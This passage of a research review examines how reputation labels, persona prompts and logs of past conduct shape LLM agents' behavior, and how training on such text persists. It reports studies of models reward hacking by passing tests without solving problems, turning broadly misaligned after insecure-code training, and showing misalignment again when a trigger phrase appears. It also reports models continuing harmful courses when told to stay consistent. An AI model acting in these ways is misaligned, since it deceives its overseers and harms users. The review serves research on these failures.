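The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that the models were not just playing a role, since an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. If Marks and colleagues are right, an assistant is always playing some character, and asking it to be neutral doesn't stop it from playing ChatGPT. For reputation labels, it may not matter much whether the models were playing a role, because the ratings changed either way.

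The post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, on the forum LessWrong, tests how firmly newer models hold on to an identity from their prompt. The author gave each of five models a description of what it was, often with deliberate contradictions, and had it rate how much it would like to switch to various alternatives. Averaged across the models, the contradictory identity in the prompt got the highest rating in 36 of 48 setups, mostly because GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 always preferred the identity they already had.

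The more capable models were less attached to their assigned identities. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions. It sometimes decided that someone had planted them, possibly as an attack, and kept only the parts that made sense. GPT-5.2 seldom referred to the assigned identity and tended to judge the options as its ordinary assistant self. The test measured only stated preferences, but it suggests that a capable agent might examine a label before accepting it.

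### Praise and criticism

Labels can also describe ability. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, added encouraging, provocative or critical remarks to reasoning problems. With GPT-3.5, all three kinds of remark raised average accuracy across nine tasks, although criticism would have lowered it if the model conformed to such remarks. Much of the gain came from a single task, tracking seven objects as people swapped them.

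| Remark added | Accuracy, all nine tasks | Accuracy without the object-tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| Encouraging | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Provocative | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Critical | 58.5% | 61.3% |

Without that task, encouragement still helped by about two points, while criticism made almost no difference. This looks like the pattern among Kraut's charity donors, where praise seemed to work better than an insult. But the remarks were not pure descriptions, since one of the critical ones, "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes", was a threat. The three models in the experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are also now far out of date.

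Criticism tended to lower GPT-3.5's rating of its own ability, but its average accuracy did not fall.

### When models describe themselves one way and act another

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap of this kind. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were given either a default prompt or an agreeable persona. They filled in a standard personality questionnaire, then took a test of sycophancy, the habit of giving in to other people's opinions. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after seeing a user's opposing opinion. More agreeable people tend to yield more in this way.

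The researchers then tested how well each measure could be used to identify the models with the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the agreeable persona by between 37 and 81, depending on how the persona was worded. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.38, where 1 would mean that sycophancy was no help in identifying the persona. Similarly, models given a persona with strong self-control described themselves as more disciplined but took about as many risks in a card game.

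Taken at face value, these results suggest that an agent labeled "reliable" might call itself reliable and otherwise behave as before. But the personas named general traits, and the tests measured behavior the prompts had not mentioned. A model could accept that it is agreeable without concluding that it should change its mind about a moral dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, "defector" names one of the two choices, so an agent has much less to infer. The models also answered without reasoning at length first, and reasoning might help a model connect a trait to an action.

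A model may also understand a character and still not portray it accurately. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* using the trust game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The researchers first had three models predict how much different kinds of people would send. The same models then played 50 characters who varied in age, education and personality.

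The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted order of each set of groups and the order in the actual games, where 1 means the orders match and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2, 0.50 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and zero for the smaller one. All three models correctly predicted the order for openness to experience, but their predictions of how much of the variation in gifts it would explain were off by about 55 percentage points. With only 50 characters, some of the group averages must have been unreliable, so even a perfectly consistent model would have made some errors.

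Mannekote and colleagues also put beliefs into the prompt. Reminding a model of its own predictions made its play more consistent with them in some cases. Beliefs chosen by the researchers that differed from the model's own tended to reduce consistency. These beliefs were about groups of people rather than about the model, but an agent might likewise follow a label more consistently when it matches the agent's predictions about its own behavior.

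### From personas to reputation labels

Persona experiments probably overstate how much a label would change an agent's view of itself, because most personas are instructions rather than descriptions. The name experiments are a better guide because a name contains no instruction. In those experiments, names affected which side the models favored, usually modestly, but favoring a side is a different behavior from keeping promises.

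A reputation label is also presented as earned, which could make it more persuasive than an arbitrary persona. But if the agent can see its record and the label contradicts it, the agent may behave inconsistently instead of conforming to the label or defying it. Marks and colleagues compare a model that holds contradictory beliefs about its character to an actor with conflicting stage directions, who may give a confused performance.

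Good and bad labels may also differ in how much they change behavior. Developers already train assistants to be helpful and honest, so "reliable" adds little to how a model would already describe itself, while "defector" leaves more room for change. That would be the opposite of the pattern among people, for whom there is better evidence that flattering labels work. But the same training could also lead a model to reject an insulting label, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes rejected the contradictions in its prompt. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the model.

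Where the label appears also matters. In most of these experiments, the identity was in the system prompt, which developers train models to treat as authoritative. A registry entry would more often arrive through a search tool or a message from another agent, and developers train models to treat such text more cautiously because it may contain an attack.

The entry may identify the agent by a wallet address or an identification number instead of "you". The agent then has to recognize the address or number as its own, which isn't trivial. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered that they were Claude 2.0. An agent that doesn't recognize its own entry can't take the label as a description of itself, but its partners can still read the label and treat the agent accordingly.

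## What happens when an agent sees its own record?

Most agents keep a running log of their recent actions in the context, so an agent almost certainly sees what it has done, even though it may not recognize its own registry entry. A registry would compute its labels from a similar record. Several experiments have changed the record and measured what the model did next, but none is the direct test described earlier, which appears not to have been run yet.

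Two experiments came close to isolating the effect of an agent seeing its own record. Jung and colleagues computed a score from a history and included a control condition with no score, but the score described the model's opponent. It also always appeared with the moves it summarized, so its separate effect is unknown even for opponents. In Ren and colleagues' simulations, agents read reputations they had written for themselves, but the comparison condition removed everyone's reputations, not just the agent's own.

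Without a direct test, we need to know why a record affects an agent. Suppose an agent sees three defections in a row in its log and defects again. This could be imitation, in which the model continues a pattern in the text. It could be obedience, in which the model takes the log as a hint that the operator wants more defections. The third possibility, and the only one that would be a self-description effect, is self-inference, in which the model concludes that it is the kind of agent that defects.

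Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, the idea behind the experiment with paid petition signers, describes self-inference in people. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes an agent with this process built in. The program summarizes the agent's recent behavior, then has the model answer three questions: what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what a person like that would do. Most agents lack this step, so researchers have to infer from their behavior which explanation applies.

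### Repeating mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's past errors affect its performance on a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so an old error did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

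The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were by turn 100. Very large models handled a long history of correct answers almost perfectly, but errors in it still made them less accurate. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Imitation may therefore matter much less for agents that reason, although an agent playing a repeated game has more cause to look back at its history than one adding numbers.

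Models also copy other people's mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on difficult multiple-choice questions after showing them wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated one already in the context, whether it came from the user or from the model's earlier turns. Some of these matches would have happened by chance, since there are only a few wrong options. But if models copy users' mistakes too, much of the effect doesn't require the model to draw any conclusion about itself.

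A model can recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a faulty draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B performed much worse than usual even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than they had without a draft.

An experiment with newer agents found an effect that copying can't explain. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. At each of the 319 stopping points, the agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with one of four versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the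 end.

| History shown to the model | Correct entries |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Unchanged, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history hurt performance, probably because it made an unfinished task look finished. The models seem to have used the record as evidence about the state of the grid. If they were simply copying, the rewritten history should have helped, because it contained the right value.

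Of the things tested in these experiments, the note is the most like a comment attached to an agent's record. It was compared with a well-matched control of the same length in the same place, and it led to correction rather than more mistakes. But the note also gave the model the right answer, which a label such as "unreliable" would not. The models were continuing work that a different model had started, so they may have had no reason to treat the mistake as their own.

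### Continuing a harmful course

A reputation usually concerns choices rather than accidents such as arithmetic errors. The scenarios in *History Anchors* had models choose whether to continue doing harm. In one, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan their revision. The model must then choose whether to tell the instructor, hand the material over for an official ruling, quietly keep using it, or share answers with allies.

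Given a history of three harmful actions, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never continued the harm under a neutral prompt, but nearly always did when told to stay consistent with the history. For these models, this strongly favors obedience over the other two explanations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro often continued the harm even under the neutral prompt, but their results are harder to interpret. When Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options, Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47% and DeepSeek's from 48% to 42%, so Gemini's original rate was partly due to where the options appeared in the list. No test combined the neutral prompt with a harmless history, so we also can't tell how often these models would have chosen a harmful option without a harmful history.

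Rodríguez Salgado invented the prior actions and switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning could weaken imitation. But a model's real record might affect it more than an invented one. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained as assistants can recognize text they generated, and that their predictions become more confident when they do. These models can also report when someone else has written part of their reply.

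The leading models' refusals may not extend to ordinary defection either. Developers train models to avoid serious harm, such as concealing a disease outbreak, but that training is much less likely to affect whether a model keeps more points in a game. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, models that saw only their own scripted history of favoring their group typically then favored it by about 5 points out of 10, although GPT-6 Astra barely did.

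### Does GPT-4o change its mind to match its actions?

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o adjusts its opinions to fit what it has done. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated subject. The researchers then reminded it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge, and had it rate Putin on four questions.

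In half of the 900 runs, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. People who write such essays tend to change their attitudes more, or only, when they believe they had a choice. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favorable.

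| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated subject | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favorable and unfavorable essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three-quarters of the effect was present when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of the effect may have come from favorable or unfavorable text carrying over into later answers, but argue that carryover can't explain why choice made it larger. They also checked whether GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, but adjusting for the essays' quality and tone did not noticeably shrink the difference.

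Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first of the group's two experiments, but sometimes had the user supply the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay either way, which is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't depend on the model's own actions. But they did not vary how much choice the model was given, which was the basis of the original claim about selfhood. They argue that small changes in wording often have large and unexpected effects on models, so the effect of choice can be explained without a self.

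Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) responded in *Reply to Cummins et al* that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and that their own claim was only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. Even if they are right, the experiment measured opinions about a politician in one model that is now old. It did not test whether GPT-4o changed its view of itself or acted differently.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested more directly whether a model treats its own past answers differently from those of others. They had eight models answer moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with an answer the model had not preferred, attributed to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favor the planted answer over its original one in 91% of cases when the planted answer was attributed to itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and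 17% when it was attributed to another AI.

This seems to conflict with the finding that authorship made no difference to the Putin effect. One possible reason for the difference is that an essay contains arguments, which can influence a model regardless of who wrote them, while a bare number gives the model little information besides its source.

The effect was much weaker in newer models. The five models that Wang and Koch class as newer adopted the answer attributed to themselves in 12% to 42% of cases. All five still adopted it more often than an answer attributed to another AI. The difference ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen 3.7 Max.

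Wang and Koch also varied the sentence that introduced the planted answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 81% of cases when the sentence began "Note that your previous answer was". The rate fell to 13% without "your" and to 24% without "Note that". GPT-4o responded strongly only to the two phrases together, so it may have been obeying what it read as a hint to give the same answer again. Qwen 3.7 Max's results fit self-inference better, because "your" had about the same effect with or without "Note that". Neither phrase made much difference to GPT-5.4.

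Attributing an answer to a model did not make the model defend it more firmly. When Wang and Koch argued for the original answer, GPT-4o kept the planted answer in 26% of the cases where it had adopted it, regardless of whose answer it was said to be.

### Sticking with a failing investment

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it themselves. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It resembles conformity to a record, since the earlier decision affects the next one even when circumstances no longer support it.

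Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who invested $10 million in one of two divisions of a company. It then learned how that division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment.

| Who chose the division | Further investment after poor results | Further investment after good results |
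|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

o4-mini did not escalate its commitment after poor results, and gave the division slightly less money when the original choice had been its own than when it had not. In those runs, the prompt also warned the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more cautious. When advising another executive, o4-mini never supported putting more money into a division that had done badly.

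Escalation did appear when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 46.2% of runs when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. However, the reported figures are inconsistent. The average shares given to one division were 46% and 99% in the two groups, which should produce an overall average of about 73%, but the paper reports 49%. The experiment also didn't include pairs that had inherited the first decision for comparison, so it can't show that the model's own past choice mattered.

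Barkett and colleagues told o4-mini it was a vice president who had championed a declining division for over 20 years. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. They attribute this largely to identity, but the character also had stock options tied to the division, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay. With no control group, the experiment can't separate the effect of identity from that of financial incentive, or either from the effect of being told to play a particular character.

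### What a label could add

If records affect agents mainly because agents imitate their own past behavior, adding the label "defector" to a record of three defections should have little effect, since the agent can already see the pattern. If agents are mainly obeying what they take to be instructions, the label's wording and position would matter more than its accuracy, since an agent might take "defector" in its operator's instructions as a hint about how to play.

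A label could influence agents most if they infer what they are like from what they have done, because it would make that inference for them. Models may also have too little information about their own behavior to dispute the label. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with what they actually did in nine evaluations. The predictions matched the models' behavior no better than their answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The models also predicted less harmful behavior from themselves than from a generic agent. A model might therefore accept the label "reliable" more readily than "defector", which would contradict its favorable predictions about itself.

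How the agent learns that the record is its own may also matter. The main hypothesis of *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) is that a model judges text more favorably when the text appears in one of its own earlier turns than when it is told that it wrote the text. If the same is true of conduct, a registry entry would affect an agent less than its own log would.

Labels also exaggerate small differences between records. Under the scoring rule used earlier, an agent with seven cooperations and three defections is labeled "reliable", while one with six and four is labeled "mixed". An agent imitating its record should behave almost the same in both cases, but one that takes the label as a description of itself might not. Labels could therefore have their largest effect on agents whose records show no clear tendency.

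## Can a description of past behavior become lasting through training?

A label stops affecting an agent when someone clears the context, unless training has built the effect into a model's weights. Developers could train a later model on logs of what agents did, public ratings of that behavior, or agents' notes on their own performance. No one appears to have published a study that trained a model on a registry's labels, but researchers have tested each of these kinds of text in other settings.

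### First-person reactions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from Aaron Beck's theory that people's core beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events, what they notice and whether they try. They chose six beliefs in three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 340 brief reactions to everyday situations. The reactions expressed the belief but almost never named it. The researchers then trained six versions of each of ten open models, one per belief.

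The trained models answered 60 questions of kinds the training had not covered, such as how they would cope with a situation or why something had happened. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose each belief about 17% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

Some of the beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. The tests covered five sets of trained models, three of which were repeat runs of Llama 3.1 8B. In four of the five sets, models trained as "worthless" were 12.5 to 15.3 points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained as "worthy". In the fifth, the difference was 6.9 points. Models trained as "incapable" chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as "capable" ones, even on questions that both could answer correctly. These comparisons are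 between opposite beliefs, so they don't show how much either belief alone changed a model's behavior.

Models trained on any of the three negative beliefs stated less confidence in their answers and did worse on questions about social situations than models trained on the opposite belief. But the beliefs had no consistent effect on whether models accepted a user's wrong answer, which the researchers call conformity. Every version refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests. In a trust game, the share of money sent by "worthless" models was only 2 to 4 percentage points smaller than the share sent by "worthy" models. This game is the closest of these tasks to cooperation, and the result suggests that a model can learn a negative belief about itself without treating others much worse. But none of the six beliefs was about being honest or keeping promises, so a belief such as "I am a defector"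 might have a larger effect on cooperation.

Wu and colleagues also presented the same reactions in four ways. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in how often three models chose the trained belief.

| How the training text presented the reactions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| As the thoughts of someone called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
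| As entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| As examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

A public rating is more like the report about Sam than like the model's own replies, so it would probably have a weaker effect than a transcript of the agent talking about itself. But a model trained on Sam's thoughts changed its answers about itself as well as about Sam, so a registry entry might influence a later model even if it doesn't recognize the entry as its own.

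Training may matter mainly because its effects last. Putting a belief in the prompt instead reproduced the effects on behavior in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The trained beliefs remained when the researchers removed the training prompt or replaced it with an ordinary assistant prompt, although the shift fell to 44–88% of its original size.

### A model's own record

The reactions in that experiment were invented, whereas a registry would record real behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* tested what happens when a model learns from a record of its own behavior.

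Without such training, the rates that models predicted for themselves correlated with their measured rates at only 0.04. Showing the models their own results from other parts of the same test raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same information. A model therefore seems to be no better than another model at predicting its behavior from its reputation.

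The researchers then trained four models on statistics about their own behavior. Each training example showed a group of yes-or-no questions and asked how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer "yes" to. The correct answer was the rate at which that model had answered "yes" before. This is very close to training a model on a reputation score, since the number summarized the model's own past behavior.

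The main measure was how much more readily a model endorsed a behavior when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". After training, the models predicted this tendency much better in new categories of questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But training also changed the tendency itself, by about 27 percentage points in Llama and 4 to 12 points in the other three models, so Llama had partly learned to describe its behavior before training.

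These results don't show that the models came to fit their records. The researchers report how far each model's behavior moved, but not whether it moved towards the recorded rates. They also trained the models only on true records, so we can't tell whether the content of the records caused the change or whether any similar training would have had the same effect. On a test of demographic bias, training on the record made three of the four models more typical of models in general, which isn't what we would expect if each model were conforming to its own reputation.

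### Labeling misconduct in training

Logs of bad behavior pose a more obvious danger, since a model trained on them may learn to behave the same way or worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it in ordinary tests when the user in the training data had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

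Anthropic found a similar effect of framing in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models. They found that emergent misalignment fell substantially when the prompts presented reward hacking as acceptable, so that the same behavior no longer counted as cheating.

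The technique, called inoculation prompting, can also reduce the reward hacking itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model entirely on solutions that cheated. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the test provided, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than after the same training without that request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The wording could matter a great deal, as in an experiment on sycophancy where "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

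An insulting label can work as well as permission. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. In three experiments, this greatly reduced emergent misalignment when the line was later removed. Their explanation is that the line makes the conduct less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

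This could apply to reputation labels. In the earlier example, the model gave defection a probability of 0.22 without the label "defector" and 0.55 with it. When a model learns from an example of an action it gave probability *p*, standard training raises the log-odds of that action in proportion to 1 − *p*. For a log of a defection, the increase is therefore proportional to 0.78 if the log has no label, but only 0.45 if it begins with "this agent is a defector". The model should learn less from the labeled log about how to behave in general, and more about how to behave when the word "defector" appears.

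That second lesson could cause misalignment later. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculated models with prompts that resembled the training data, and the misalignment often came back. GPT-4.1 models trained on the "legitimate purpose" version of the insecure code almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o models barely showed the effect.

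Sometimes even a prompt with the opposite meaning triggered the trained behavior. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. They still did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied widely between training runs. If reputation labels worked in the same way, a model trained on labeled logs might behave well until the word "defector" appeared in its context, even in an entry saying that it was not a defector.

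Misalignment was weaker when GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself. Given the original training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. A successor trained on its predecessor's logs would also be learning from another model's text, though the two models might write similarly.

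How far a habit spreads also depends on the character the model was playing when it learned the habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, each on one of four habits, including reward hacking and mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They compared the internal activity each prompt produced with that of the model's default assistant character. The more similar the two were, the more widely the habit spread to other prompts, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

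They also changed this closeness directly by first training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default. Sycophancy that the model then learned under that prompt spread much further. The gap between the sycophancy rate under the playful prompt and the average rate under other prompts fell from 26 points to about 6. Most commercial agents probably run on prompts close to the default assistant, so bad habits learned from their logs would spread most easily.

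### Reading about AI

Ratings and news reports describe conduct without showing it in dialogue. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI affect a model that reads them during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, such as invented news articles and stories, which made up about 1% of their training text. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

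The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the extra documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
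| Usual amount, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good descriptions had a much larger effect than bad ones, and only the good ones affected scenarios that the extra documents had not covered. The evidence that labels affect people is also stronger for flattering labels. But the usual training text already contains many stories about dangerous AI, so the model may have learned little from more of them.

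The models were then trained further to be helpful and safe, and tested with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on the usual text. The model pretrained on more text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one pretrained on the usual text, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples later in pretraining instead, some of the harm lasted. They trained only one model of each kind, and multiple-choice answers from small models are weak evidence about what a modern agent would do.

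A few examples of behavior can affect a model more than a large amount of description. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens, or word fragments, about AI dispatchers that followed a charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that favored the cheapest crew cut this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. If reputations work similarly, training on an agent's logs would affect its successor far more than training on its ratings, and the successor might describe itself as reliable while defecting.

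Training on descriptions of other people's behavior can also change how a model behaves. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained versions of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 documents describing how people use AI assistants. The documents described the same tasks and settings for every version, but the users mostly wanted to help others in one version and to exploit them in another. The researchers then put one of these models into a group of four otherwise sustainable agents that shared a limited resource. All 15 groups with a model trained on documents about exploitative users used up the resource within a simulated year, while 14 of the 15 groups with a model trained on documents about helpful users lasted the year.

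Kumar and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which new models are trained on reports about how people use AI, and those models' behavior then shapes later reports. Registries could create a similar loop. If a registry listed many agents as defectors, a model trained on it might predict that its partners will defect and so defect first, whatever its own reputation.

### How far does this resemble secondary deviation?

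In Wu and colleagues' results, a belief about the self spread to situations that the training never mentioned. This resembles the last stage of Lemert's secondary deviation, in which a person accepts the role of deviant. But the models changed because researchers trained them on certain text, not because anyone had punished or avoided them.

A model trained on logs of an earlier model's conduct can inherit that model's reputation. If thousands of agents run on the new model, one earlier agent's "defector" label could affect all of them, including those with clean records, much as a stereotype about a group can affect all its members.

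Developers also have more control over a model's training than anyone has over a person's memories. They can leave the registry out of the training data, or add examples of better conduct afterwards. But Dubiński and colleagues found that adding good examples can leave some of the bad behavior in place. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The model then appeared aligned in ordinary tests, but a prompt resembling the original coding tasks still produced misaligned answers about ten times as often, though in only 0.4% of cases.

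## How do agents treat others who carry a visible label?

According to labeling theory, labels also affect people's behavior through the reactions of others, as when employers turn away someone with a conviction. Similarly, an agent could come to fit a label it has never read, but only if the label changes how other agents treat it and that treatment changes its behavior.

Suppose a registry labels an agent a "defector", and its partners then cooperate with it in 40% of rounds instead of 80%. If the agent's own cooperation rate falls half as much as its partners' did, it will cooperate 20 percentage points less often. If it ignores how its partners behave, the label won't affect its conduct.

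Most experiments have tested only whether labels change how agents treat each other. Most also use group labels, such as a color or the name of a model family. Unlike a label such as "defector", which an agent earns through its own conduct, group labels carry no information about what an agent has done. These experiments therefore show how readily agents react to a label, but not how they would react to an informative one.

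### Arbitrary groups

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues found that people favor members of their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Lee (2026) ran a similar test on six small open models in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*. Each simulation lasted 500 turns and had 20 agents, split evenly between two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, one agent chose how to act towards another picked at random. It could compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, gossip, criticize or do something neutral. Every action except the neutral one raised or lowered trust scores, which ranged from 0 to 1.

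When the prompts hid the other agents' groups, agents trusted both groups almost equally. When the prompts showed them, every model came to trust its own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100. No model criticized or gossiped more when groups were visible, but agents directed more of their friendly actions to their own group and more of their neutral ones to the other. An auditor who only counted each type of action would probably miss this favoritism. The size of the trust gap depends heavily on Lee's scoring rules. The prompts also showed agents their current trust scores, so early favoritism could influence later choices.

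*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) also found bias between arbitrary groups, using 64 agents and allocations in which one side's gain was the other's loss.

Group labels can also affect whose answers a model accepts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the researchers assigned a model to Group Blue, the rate rose to 16.4% if the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2% if they were Green. The gap was much larger among people in a 1990 experiment, who conformed 58% of the time with their own group and 8% with another.

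Most of the group effects disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Soffer and colleagues also described some peers as safety-aligned, which is closer to a reputation label because it is a claim about quality. This description changed how often models conformed overall, but they still favored their own group.

### Factions

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested whether labels would divide agents with a common goal. Groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from three to five families of open models, played two games. In Leader Election, at least three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In Exclusion, each round, about two-thirds had to agree on which agent to remove, until only a few remained. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained anything by siding with its own family. In each round, every agent voted and sent a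 message to two others of its choice.

Some groups saw every agent's true model family. Others saw family names that had been shuffled so that every agent carried a false one. Others saw colors instead of names, and the rest saw no labels.

To find out which agents followed one another, the researchers built an agreement graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent it messaged. The arrow's weight is how often the recipient's next vote matched the vote the sender announced. If A messages B in ten rounds and B then votes as A did in seven of them, the arrow from A to B has a weight of 0.7. An algorithm also used the number of matching votes to sort the agents into clusters. The table gives the range of scores for how well these clusters matched the families the agents saw, or their true families if they saw no labels. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means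 it is perfect.

| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

With shuffled names, the clusters matched the agents' true families much less closely, scoring 0.03 to 0.29. This suggests that the agents were responding to the labels rather than recognizing related models by their writing style. Color labels also divided the groups, so the reputations of particular model families can't fully explain the divisions.

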